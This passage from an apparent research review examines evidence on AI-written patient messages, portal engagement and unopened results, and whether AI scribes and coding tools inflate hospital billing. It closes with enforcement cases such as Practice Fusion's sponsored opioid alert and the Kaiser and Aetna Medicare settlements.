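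Choosing a disclosure's wording by its popularity can also make it less accurate. Participants ranked five statements, and their favourite was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Doctors had made only minimal changes to the AI's replies, so this statement would have overstated the doctor's role. The replies came from GPT-3.5 in 2023, and attitudes may have changed since. None of the participants was waiting for real advice, and doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy first, so the ratings are weak evidence of how patients would respond to an unchecked draft.

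AI explanations of medical records also get good ratings. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants preferred the AI's explanation to the original note in 70.0% of 270 comparisons. But people can like an explanation without feeling calmer after reading it. A randomised trial has now measured both understanding and anxiety.

In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave 803 people recruited online either a radiologist's brain scan report or a version simplified by a language model. The simplified version raised the average score on a seven-point quiz from 5.61 to 5.78, a small but statistically significant gain. Average anxiety was almost identical, at 3.24 with the simplified report and 3.23 with the original. People who understood more were slightly more anxious,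 whichever version they had read.

This is good evidence against assuming that plainer language will calm people, at least for this one report. But the participants were reading about a stranger's brain, and most were well educated and understood the original fairly well. A frightened patient with less schooling might gain more from the simplified version, or might be more alarmed by it. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* measured anxiety in 100 real heart patients and 85 relatives, but everyone received both the standard report and the AI version. Without a group that saw only the standard report, it is hard to separate the effect of the AI version from the effect of getting the results.

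Neither Alarifi's trial nor the Duke experiment followed people who could question a chatbot as often as they liked. Someone with health anxiety might ask about the same headache every night, feel better for an hour and then ask again. A developer who counted return visits would regard her as a loyal user. To tell whether the chatbot was helping her, the developer would have to measure her anxiety over weeks and see whether she could eventually stop asking about the headache.

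### People who do not log in

The log is even less informative about people who rarely appear in it. This table gives the share of test results that patients never opened in 2024, calculated from Steitz and colleagues' published counts for Vanderbilt.

| Patients | Results never opened |
|---|---|
| Preferred language English | 17.6% |
| Preferred language Spanish | 32.6% |
| Another preferred language | 42.3% |
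| White | 15.9% |
| Black | 30.9% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 13.8% |
| Aged 85 or over | 33.4% |

The portal was available only in English and Spanish, which probably helps explain the highest figure. Uninsured patients never opened 73% of their results, but the same calculation for 2022 and 2023 gives 28%. A change in how the hospital classified insurance or chose the tests may account for part of the 73%.

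The laboratory had flagged 68.2% of the unopened results as abnormal, compared with 64.1% of the opened ones. A hospital that assumed patients who stay offline need little attention would be wrong about many of them. Some will have heard their results by phone or at an appointment, but others will not have heard at all, and the log does not distinguish between these groups.

Disability and poor internet access can hide need in the same way. A blind patient whose screen reader cannot handle the results page may phone the clinic, and a man who has used up his mobile data may wait until his next visit. *Capturing the Impact of Patient Portals* describes patients who gave up on creating an account after running into technical problems.

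People can lose a service if they don't engage with it enough. Kilkari, run by India's health ministry, is the world's largest mobile programme for maternal and child health. According to *Learning to Call* (2025), it can drop women who listen to less than 25% of its messages for six consecutive weeks. A woman who shares a phone with her husband might miss most calls because he has it at work. The paper tests an algorithm that learns when each woman is likely to answer, which could keep her in the programme. Training AI on engagement may reduce exclusion in this case, because the algorithm fits the calls to each woman's availability.

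SAHELI's reward could work less well for a woman who has no phone signal for most of the week. The formula ranks women higher if a call would increase their listening. A call would add little to hers, so she would rank low however much she needs advice. ARMMAN would need another way to find her, such as a home visit.

### A trial of notification policies

Researchers could settle much of this by randomising how hospitals notify patients. One group would receive notifications of new results by default, a second would receive none unless they asked, and a third would choose, when the doctor ordered the test, whether to be notified immediately or get a call from a clinician first. Researchers could also randomise the wording within the first group, comparing a neutral message with a more urgent but still accurate one.

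The researchers would need to measure anxiety on a validated scale before and after each result, and again some weeks later. They would also need to record how soon patients with serious results began treatment, how many abnormal results nobody acted on, and health outcomes suited to the test, such as blood sugar in people with diabetes. They would record logins, opened results and messages too, so that they could see whether higher engagement went with better or worse outcomes. They should include people who have never used the portal, and interview them by phone in their own language.

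The methods already exist. LowSalt4Life 2 randomises individual notifications, and *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (2026) reports a similar trial in people with high blood pressure. Vanderbilt has shown that a hospital can link patients' answers about anxiety to its records of what they opened. If 4.6% of patients become more anxious under one policy, a trial would need about 2,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6.6% under another. Delayed treatment is rarer, so studying it would take far more patients, but more than 200,000 people viewed results at Vanderbilt alone in 2024.

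## Insurance claims data on AI documentation and coding completeness

An insurance claim, like a portal log, records what someone did but not why. Claims show that American clinicians and hospitals now bill for more complex care than they did a few years ago. One study with a comparison group links a small part of the increase to AI scribes. Whether the added diagnoses and higher visit levels are accurate is disputed, and most organisations that publish on this question have a financial stake in the answer.

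### How a fuller note raises the bill

Suppose David, who has diabetes and high blood pressure, sees his doctor about a sore knee. During the visit she also increases the dose of his blood pressure tablets. She is running late, so she types only two lines about the knee. From that note, a coder can justify only a level 3 visit. An AI scribe would have recorded the knee, the blood pressure reading, the new dose and a conversation about his diabetes. That note would show the doctor managing several conditions and changing a prescription, which supports level 4, and the insurer would pay more.

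David's doctor did that work, so level 4 is correct. Suppose instead that she never discussed the tablets, and David only mentioned his diabetes while talking about his holiday. If the scribe still lists both conditions as problems she managed and she signs the draft, the insurer receives the same claim.

Futurism's *AI Is Causing Healthcare Costs to Surge*, which summarises reporting by the news site STAT, describes software that detects when a doctor is discussing a urinary infection and offers to add it to the visit's diagnoses. According to the article, providers can also earn more without changing any billing codes by filling the time saved with appointments. At FMOL Health, clinicians with scribes saw 22% more patients.

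The extra money for a hospital stay comes mainly from secondary diagnoses. Suppose Maria loses more blood than usual while giving birth, and a blood test the next morning shows a low red cell count. Coding software scans her notes and test results and proposes acute posthemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells caused by bleeding. Once a clinician documents the diagnosis and a coder accepts it, it counts as a complication and moves her stay into a higher-paying group.

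According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes count as complications in this way. Medicare limits this status to conditions that would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients. The hospital gets the higher payment even if Maria goes home on the usual day.

### Accuracy and inflation

If Maria never had anaemia, the added code is false. If she had it and needed treatment, the code corrects an omission, and the hospital deserved the money. If she had mild anaemia that did not change her care, the code is accurate, but the insurer pays more for the same treatment. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, warns that more intensive coding with AI would raise spending even if it were accurate. Payers set the price of a complicated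 stay when hospitals were leaving out many mild complications, so that price is too high if hospitals start to code them all.

Researchers have two main tests. They can check in the claims whether treatment increased along with the diagnosis, which is cheap but misses unbilled care. Or a clinician can read the patient's chart and judge whether the diagnosis meets accepted criteria. Chart review is more accurate but slow, and the result depends on the criteria and on who employs the reviewer.

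A coding tool can add only correct codes and still make a hospital's billing total less accurate. Suppose 100 patients have 100 billable conditions between them. Their records omit ten of these and include ten that the patients do not have, so the hospital bills for 100. Software that searches only for omissions finds the missing ten. Coding completeness rises from 90% to 100%, but the hospital now bills for 110 conditions because it has no tool to look for the ten false ones.

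### Physicians with and without a scribe at UCSF

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest study of office visits. It used records of outpatient visits at UCSF Health, the University of California San Francisco's health system, from January 2023 to April 2025. Its analysis of individual visits included about 1.2 million visits with 1,565 physicians, of whom 698 adopted one of two AI scribes and 867 did not.

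The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change among other physicians over the same period. If adopters' weekly billing rose by three relative value units (RVUs) and other physicians' rose by one, the estimated effect of the scribe would be two RVUs. A new billing rule or a general increase in illness would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. The two groups had followed similar trends before the scribes arrived, which makes the comparison more credible.

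Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they would have if they had followed the other physicians' trend, which is worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. They also had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit.

The extra billing per visit is worth only about $1.30 at the same rates. At ten visits a week, roughly the average in these data, it would add 0.4 RVUs, or less than a quarter of the weekly gain. Most of the $3,044 therefore probably came from seeing more patients, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole sum to more intensive coding. The per-visit figure may be an underestimate, however, because the study counted all visits by physicians with access to a scribe, including those in which they did not use it.

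Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often. This is only mildly reassuring, because an insurer can pay an inflated claim without reading the note, and the study ended six months before the insurer Cigna introduced the automatic reductions described below.

Physicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, and those who did may have been planning to see more patients anyway. Holmgren and colleagues work for the university whose health system bought the scribes and receives the revenue, though they do not present the increase as a success. They say further research is needed to establish whether the extra RVUs reflect more care, accurate coding or upcoding.

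mHealth Spot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month* reports a similar amount of extra revenue from the five-system log study described earlier. Clinicians with scribes saw slightly more patients a week, and the extra visits brought in about $167 a month per clinician. UCSF was one of the five systems, so the two results are not fully independent.

### Six health systems from 2018 to 2024

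Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports much larger changes. Trilliant, a market intelligence company, analysed insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. The table shows the share of visits these systems billed at level 4 or 5.

| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
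|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

Trilliant summarises these increases as 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. The study cannot isolate the scribes' effect because it has no comparison group of systems without them. Most of the study period also came before the tools were common. In January 2021, new billing rules removed the lowest code for new patients and based the level of a visit on the difficulty of the decisions or the total time, with less emphasis on the documented history and examination. This change could raise billing levels everywhere without any AI.

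An earlier analysis by Trilliant allows a rough comparison. Across American physician offices, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. That is 6.5 points in five years for level 4 alone. In the six systems, the share billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 points in six years, so much of that increase would probably have happened without scribes.

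The study's comparison of 2021 with 2024 is more useful, since both years fall after the rule change. Among established patients, high-level billing rose for every broad group of diagnoses. For mental disorders it rose from 63.1% to 72.6%, but for ear diseases only from 33.1% to 35.0%. Clinicians may still have been adjusting to the new rules during those years, and the comparison again includes only systems that adopted scribes.

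All six systems earn more from a level 4 visit than from a level 3 visit, so coding could become inflated in all of them without any coordination. Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require some kind of conspiracy among vendors or physicians in unrelated systems. That may be true of deliberate fraud, but it does not rule out inflation driven by the shared payment incentive.

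### Anaemia after childbirth

Hospital claims make it easier to compare a diagnosis with its treatment. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, made this comparison for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 34 insurers that cover about a third of Americans. Those insurers pay these hospital bills, so they benefit if regulators or employers conclude that hospitals overcharge.

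The analysis covered hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025, paid for by plans with about 62 million members. It counted only stays whose payment depends on recorded complications. The share billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others.

Wennberg and colleagues then compared diagnoses of acute posthemorrhagic anaemia after childbirth with blood transfusions, a common treatment for severe cases. They split the hospitals by whether their use of the diagnosis had grown by more than 30%.

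| Share of maternity stays | Fast-growth hospitals, 2022 | Fast-growth hospitals, 2025 | Other hospitals, 2022 | Other hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded with this anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion recorded | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growth hospitals, anaemia diagnoses rose by 8.3 percentage points and transfusions by 0.4 points, or about one extra transfusion for every 20 extra diagnoses. The number of women with severe anaemia is unlikely to have tripled so suddenly.

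The starting figures, however, support part of the hospitals' defence. In 2022 the fast-growth hospitals coded anaemia about half as often as the others, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up could explain an increase from 4% to about 8%, but not the further increase to 12.3%. The researchers also chose the fast-growth group because its use of the code had increased, so the large increase is partly a result of that choice.

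### The chart audit and the objection to transfusions

The brief also quotes a senior clinical executive at one Blue Cross plan, who described the plan's audit of charts from a hospital system among the largest outliers in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the system's use of the anaemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. The plan reviewed cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria.

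If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the system's maternity patients had anaemia that met the criteria and appeared on the bill. A little of the increase from the 2.9% coded in 2022 could reflect correction of past under-coding, but most would be inflated coding. This is the strongest evidence of inaccurate coding in any of these studies, but it is limited. The brief does not state how many charts the plan reviewed or which criteria it used, the reviewer worked with the insurer, and an extreme outlier cannot represent hospitals in general.

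Cheryl Ericson, a nurse who works for a firm that advises hospitals on documentation, objected in RACmonitor to the use of transfusions as a test. She points out that the official rules allow a secondary diagnosis if it required clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or more nursing care or monitoring. A woman's anaemia could therefore qualify without a transfusion if her doctors investigated it and monitored her closely. Ericson adds that safety measures introduced after 2019 may have made staff more alert to heavy bleeding.

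She is right about the rule, and Blue Cross's own data support her. Even in the hospitals with little growth, the anaemia code was about seven times as common as transfusion in both years, so a missing transfusion does not prove that a particular diagnosis was false.

Ericson suggests that drugs to make the womb contract can also indicate that staff were treating the anaemia. This is less convincing, because hospitals routinely give such a drug at birth to prevent bleeding. Greater alertness also does not easily explain why the increase was so concentrated in certain hospitals. Ericson accepts that some consultants have pushed the limits of the diagnosis and that some hospitals may over-report it. Her objection does not affect the chart audit, which judged cases by clinical criteria.

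Blue Cross could improve its test without reading any charts. A complication is supposed to be a condition that usually adds at least a day in hospital, and claims record the length of every stay. If women with the added diagnosis went home as early as similar women without it, that would be further evidence that the higher payment bought no extra care. Claims for iron infusions could also show some treatment that a count of transfusions misses.

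### How firmly the increase is tied to AI

The March brief relies mainly on timing. Coding intensity rose while hospitals were adopting AI, and it rose fastest in some hospitals and for particular diagnoses. As DHInsights notes, the research does not identify which AI tools the hospitals were using, if any. Hiring documentation consultants or retraining coders could also have raised coding intensity.

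Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's web page *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* links AI to billing more directly. The analysts looked at hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI, or whose vendor had, and saw sharp increases in complex diagnoses at many of them. At one, a measure of complexity rose by 6.7% after the hospital announced its change to AI, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. This is the right kind of comparison, but one hospital is far too few to support a general conclusion. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, Luke Chalker, one of the analysts, says that the setting of care and public health could not explain the differences between hospitals. This makes a change in coding practice more likely, though AI did not necessarily cause it.

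Wennberg and colleagues estimated coding's effect on costs by comparing actual spending with what the plans would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed. By this method, more intensive coding accounts for about 20% of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or nearly two percentage points. This estimate needs similar caution because the method counts any change in the mix as coding, including any change that occurred because patients really were sicker.

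The association's web page estimates that AI-assisted coding may be linked to $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. The detailed brief analyses only inpatient stays and gives no method for the outpatient figure. Both documents put the extra cost of the anaemia diagnosis at $22 million, but the brief describes this as the total over the three years analysed, and the web page as the cost in one year.

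In September 2026 the association published a new analysis that put the extra cost to Blue Cross at $942 million over two years, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. According to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*, the share of inpatient cases billed as medically complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025. Secondary diagnoses that moved stays into better-paid groups accounted for $653 million. One example was anaemia after major bowel surgery, which some hospitals coded much more often without a matching increase in transfusions.

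The new analysis extends the pattern beyond childbirth and covers more recent stays, but its main example uses the same treatment test, so Ericson's objection still applies. The three-point rise across all hospitals is also small enough that ageing or changes in the type of patient could explain part of it. Billing companies told Healthcare Dive that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault. Because they sell the tools, their claims need independent checking, as the insurers' claims do.

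Even if the insurers are right, AI is not the main reason American health care is becoming more expensive. *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* (Kim, 2026) describes a forecast by the consultancy PwC in which AI is the leading new source of cost pressure, but labour and supplies still account for more of the increase. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term and save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

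### The Peterson reports and what vendors promise

The Peterson institute published a broader report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, in October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, summarises its warning that payment for each service encourages hospitals to use AI for upcoding rather than to lower spending. The coverage highlights an extra $1,004 of billing a month for each doctor, from a 5% increase in level 5 visits and a 7% increase in level 4 visits. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, makes clear that this figure comes from one health system.

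The same figure appears in the institute's April report, which takes it from a document on the return on investment from Suki, an AI scribe. KLAS Research, a health technology research company, produced the document, and Suki distributes it. Axios describes the gains in the KLAS case study as "as much as" $1,000 per provider. The figure is therefore a favourable example from one vendor's sales material, and its appearances in April and October count as one finding.

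The institute's other evidence comes from a private workshop in January 2026 with leaders from insurers, health systems, technology companies and investment firms. Insurers at the workshop said that coding intensity rose as soon as hospitals switched the tools on. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, said that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity, according to Advisory Board (2026). The providers' agreement is notable because it contradicts their public position. But the comments were anonymous, and outsiders can't check which products or hospitals they referred to.

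Vendors make bigger promises than the research supports. The table converts several claims to a monthly amount for each clinician.

| Source of the figure | Extra revenue per clinician per month |
|---|---|
| Five academic health systems, compared with clinicians without a scribe | $167 |
| UCSF, compared with physicians without a scribe | $254 |
| Suki, one health system in the KLAS document | $1,004 |
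| Ambience, from a claim of $13,000 a year | $1,083 |
| Suki, as the company told STAT | $1,688 |

The last figure, from a STAT article reproduced in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), is more than six times the UCSF estimate. Vendors can choose their best customers for a case study, and a comparison of revenue before and after a purchase includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same period.

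These claims are weak evidence of how much a typical hospital would earn, but good evidence of what vendors think hospitals want to buy. Wennberg and colleagues list other examples. SmarterDx, which sells software that looks for missing diagnoses, advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent and a case study with $11.3 million a year in new revenue. Ambience's announcement about John Muir Health highlights a 4% increase in coding complexity. Dai and colleagues cite a report by Abridge that Riverside Health in Virginia, which uses its scribe, had 11% more physician work RVUs and 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments to private Medicare plans. All these examples concern how vendors sell their tools, not how they trained them.

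### The hospitals' case

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations against hospitals unsubstantiated and gives several reasons why billing would rise without being inflated. The population is ageing and chronic disease is becoming more common. Simpler treatment has moved to outpatient clinics, so the remaining inpatients are sicker on average. Billing rules and diagnostic codes have also changed. The association adds that clinicians, not software, decide the level of care, and that they have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code correctly.

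These are serious alternatives to the insurers' explanation, and the rule change alone weakens any comparison between 2018 and 2024. But the association's main evidence that patients are sicker, a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, is partly circular. The index is the average payment weight of a hospital's stays, so it rises when hospitals record more complications, even if patients are no sicker. Blood test results or age-adjusted survival rates would be more independent measures. A general increase in illness also cannot easily explain why some hospitals tripled their use of one diagnosis while others barely changed theirs.

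The stronger defence is that clinicians under-code. Dai and colleagues explain that busy clinicians leave out long-standing conditions, understate how difficult their decisions were and omit details that the rules require. Trilliant suggests that some also choose lower codes because they fear prosecution for false claims. An AI scribe could correct all of this, and David's doctor would be right to bill for the work she did. HFMA (2026), the hospital finance managers' association, quotes a provider-side expert who attributes the increase in the Blue Cross data to more accurate documentation.

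Studies from before the current AI tools give this defence mixed support. Wennberg and colleagues cite studies in which coding became more intensive between 2012 and 2019, so AI did not start the trend. But one of these studies found no matching increase in the severity of disease. If human coders were already recording complications more intensively when patients were no sicker, hospitals cannot assume that all the codes added since then correct old omissions.

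The hospital association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy, saying they describe their members as sicker when that raises their payments for private Medicare plans, and as healthier when hospitals bill them. It cites an estimate by Medicare's official advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans in 2025. This is a good reason to doubt that insurers are neutral judges of coding, but it does not show that hospitals' codes are accurate.

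In a letter to the Medicare agency, the American Hospital Association (2026) asked for vendor testing to reduce the risk that AI coding tools invent information. The association evidently accepts that the tools can make such errors, even though clinicians and coders are responsible for catching them.

The studies so far make it likely that scribes raise billing per visit a little and that at least one hospital system greatly over-coded a diagnosis. They cannot show what share of the national increase is inaccurate. To estimate it, researchers could draw a random sample of charts from hospitals that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and have reviewers check them without knowing whether the hospital was using AI when it billed for the stay. The reviewers should work for neither insurers nor hospitals, and should look for both missing and unsupported diagnoses.

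### How automatic downcoding works

Many insurers already use downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the one the clinician billed. Typically, an algorithm first flags unusual claims at level 4 or 5. It may compare a doctor's billing with that of colleagues who have similar patients, or look for claims whose level doesn't match the documentation. The insurer then pays the flagged claim one level lower, and a doctor who disagrees has to appeal and send evidence.

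Cigna introduced a policy of this kind in October 2025. Dai and colleagues report that the policy automatically reduces many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. A Cigna spokesperson told STAT that the average difference is $50 a visit.

The hospital association, whose members lose money from these reductions, objects that insurers often make them without reading the medical record and then reverse them on appeal. If this is right, downcoding relies on a proxy, just like the billing it is meant to correct. An unusual number of level 5 visits can indicate inflated coding, but a doctor may also bill many of them because her patients are unusually ill. The algorithm could penalise her while missing a colleague whose inflated claims stay close to the average.

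Insurers can also respond by lowering their rates for everyone, which moves money from clinics without AI scribes to clinics with them. Suppose ten clinics of equal size each earn $100 a visit. Eight of them buy AI scribes and now earn $105, which raises the average to $104. The insurer cuts its rates by just under 4% to bring the average back to $100. The eight clinics then earn about $101 a visit and the other two about $96. The insurer spends the same in total as it did at the start, but the clinics without scribes have lost nearly 4% of their income even though their billing has not changed.

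The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that small, rural and independent providers are the most likely to be in that position. They would then have a financial reason to buy a scribe even if it did nothing for their clinicians or patients. The institute also reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn their policies after providers and regulators opposed them, and that legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI. Nobody has yet measured how insurers' reductions affect the total cost of care.

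Some insurers may also attribute too much of their rising costs to AI. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts told STAT that its costs per visit had risen by 30% since 2021, probably because of providers' AI tools. But AI scribes were uncommon for much of that period, and STAT notes that it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Insurers are also investing heavily in AI. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and that the hospital company HCA expects savings of about $400 million.

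### False diagnoses and patients' health

Higher billing costs patients money. A patient who pays 20% of the cost of each visit pays $10 more when the bill rises by $50, and if the insurer raises premiums, other members pay more too. The claims studies document these costs far better than they document any harm to health.

A false diagnosis could also affect later care. If Maria's record wrongly includes anaemia from severe bleeding, doctors managing her next pregnancy may order extra tests or advise against the birth she wants. Another doctor may copy the diagnosis into a new note, where it looks as if that doctor reached it independently. An insurance claim shows that the hospital billed for the diagnosis, but not whether anyone later relied on it.

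The evidence that such errors harm patients is mostly anecdotal. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments by clinicians and others in online forums. One clinician had seen a couple together, a wife with an orthopaedic problem and a husband with recent gut bleeding, and the scribe's note made it look as though one patient had both. A patient with an accent, who had been in hospital with severe shingles, reported that the AI wrote at length about HIV and how it spreads, and that no one corrected the note. Another commenter left most of the AI's assessments and plans unedited.

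These accounts show how a false diagnosis can enter a record and why a clinician might miss it, since the mixed-up note about the couple read plausibly. But the commenters were anonymous, and people are more likely to post about a shocking error than an ordinary note. Atiku and Olakotan did not set out to measure how often errors occur. The comments also do not show that billing pressure caused these mistakes, which could have come from poor speech recognition or a garbled summary.

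Fuller records could also improve patients' health. Dai and colleagues suggest that patients might be treated earlier for chronic conditions that the old notes would have left out. To compare the benefits with the harms, researchers could review the charts of patients whose new diagnoses appeared after a hospital adopted AI, separate the supported diagnoses from the unsupported ones, and follow both groups of patients for a year or two. They would count the useful treatments that began because of a correct diagnosis, and the unnecessary tests, wrong prescriptions and delays that followed a false one.

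## Court and enforcement records on metrics set for medical software

Managers write targets down in training slides, bonus schemes and internal messages when they want staff to meet them. These documents can show whether a manager asked staff to bill for far more anaemia than before, whereas insurance claims can show only that the hospital system did so. Prosecutors, state investigators and courts can force organisations to hand the documents over, and parts then enter the public record.

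A record's legal status affects how far to trust it. A complaint presents one side's allegations. A company that settles without admitting liability may have done what the government alleges, or may have decided that paying was cheaper than a trial. An admission or a guilty plea is much stronger evidence, though only of the conduct it covers. A court's finding after a trial would be stronger than an allegation or a settlement because both sides would have tested the evidence, but none of the cases below has produced one.

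| Case | Metric | Means | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion, 2020 | Prescriptions of long-acting opioids | Alert with a fixed trigger | Company admitted the opioid scheme; drug maker pleaded guilty |
| Kaiser Permanente, January 2026 | Diagnoses added to old visits | Searches of past records; targets for doctors | Settled without admission |
| Aetna, March 2026 | Diagnoses that raise payment | Human coders reading charts | Settled; no determination of liability |
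| UnitedHealthcare in Massachusetts, May 2026 | Members' severity level | Nurses' forms; state software with fixed rules | Allegations, which the company rejects |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict, since 2023 | Match between forecast and actual stay | AI forecast; alleged target for staff | Allegations, which the company rejects |

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave independent doctors free medical record software funded by advertising. The software could display clinical decision support alerts, which suggest what a doctor might do for the patient whose record is open. In 2013 the company began asking an opioid maker to pay for an alert about pain. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Practice Fusion agreed not to contradict if the case went to court, states that the alert's purpose was to increase prescriptions of the maker's extended-release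 opioids.

The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that the opioid maker's marketing department financed a payment of nearly $1 million and helped to design the alert. Practice Fusion promoted the alert by citing the return the maker could expect from extra prescriptions. One measure of success was the number of patients who switched from instant-release to extended-release drugs, according to case papers quoted in *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that the plan also targeted patients who were not yet taking opioids.

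If a patient reported pain of four or higher on the pain scale twice within four months, the alert recommended a care plan and offered a menu of treatments. This looks like ordinary medical advice, and a researcher with only the software could not have told that a marketing department had helped design the alert.

Practice Fusion signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend criminal charges while a company meets set conditions. It admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, and agreed to pay just over $26 million in fines and forfeited proceeds. It also agreed to pay about $118.6 million to settle civil claims, some of which concerned 13 other sponsored alerts. The claims about those alerts remain allegations. Purdue later pleaded guilty to three felonies, one of which covered its payments to Practice Fusion in 2016, according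 to Department of Justice records.

The effect on patients is much less clear than the intent. MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* reports more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, citing court documents. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, but they might have written many of them anyway. Researchers would have to estimate the extra prescriptions by comparing similar patients whose doctors did and did not see the alert, then find out how many of the extra patients became dependent.

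### Diagnoses added at Kaiser Permanente and Aetna

The estimated $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans in 2025 is a national total, so it cannot show how any one plan obtained its extra diagnoses. Two settlements from early 2026 describe methods the government believes plans used to obtain them.

In January, Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed to pay $556 million over diagnoses submitted between 2009 and 2018. Medicare accepts a diagnosis for payment only if the record of a face-to-face visit supports it. For an outpatient visit, the condition must also have required or affected the patient's care that day. In *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the Department of Justice alleges that Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses it had not yet submitted. Kaiser allegedly sent doctors "queries" urging them to add those diagnoses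 to the notes of earlier visits, sometimes more than a year after the visit.

Suppose David saw his doctor in June about his sore knee. The following March, she receives a query about a heart condition listed in his old records, and she adds it to the June note. David may well have the condition, but the addition still breaks the rule if his heart had nothing to do with the visit.

The government also alleged that Kaiser set goals for added diagnoses for individual doctors and facilities, singled out those who fell behind, and tied bonuses to the results. Doctors and Kaiser's own compliance auditors allegedly warned that the practice was improper. If the allegations are true, Kaiser chose the metric and gained most from it, while doctors who met their goals shared in the money. Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente to pay $556M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud claims* puts the alleged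 total at about half a million diagnoses and around $1 billion, or roughly $2,000 per diagnosis. Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026) reports that Kaiser did not admit liability and that Cigna paid $172 million over similar claims in 2023.

The government's account of the Kaiser case mentions no machine-learning model, and an ordinary search of old diagnosis codes could have produced the queries. The settlement is therefore evidence about targets for staff, and only indirectly about AI.

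Aetna agreed in March to pay $117.7 million to resolve False Claims Act allegations. Of this, $106.2 million concerned a review of patients' charts for payments in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Aetna paid coders to list every condition that the charts supported. The Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* alleges that the company used these lists to submit diagnoses it had missed and collect more money, but did not withdraw earlier diagnoses that the same reviews had failed to support.

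This is the one-way correction from the earlier example, in which a hospital with 100 real conditions billed for 110. The coders may have read every chart correctly. The error would have come from how the company chose which results to act on, so replacing the coders with more accurate software would not have fixed it.

The remaining $11.5 million settled a lawsuit by a former Aetna coding auditor. She alleged that the company submitted or failed to withdraw morbid obesity diagnoses for people whose recorded body mass index was inconsistent with the diagnosis. Charts for such patients usually include the index, so a simple program could have flagged many of these conflicts. Aetna, like Kaiser, settled with no determination of liability.

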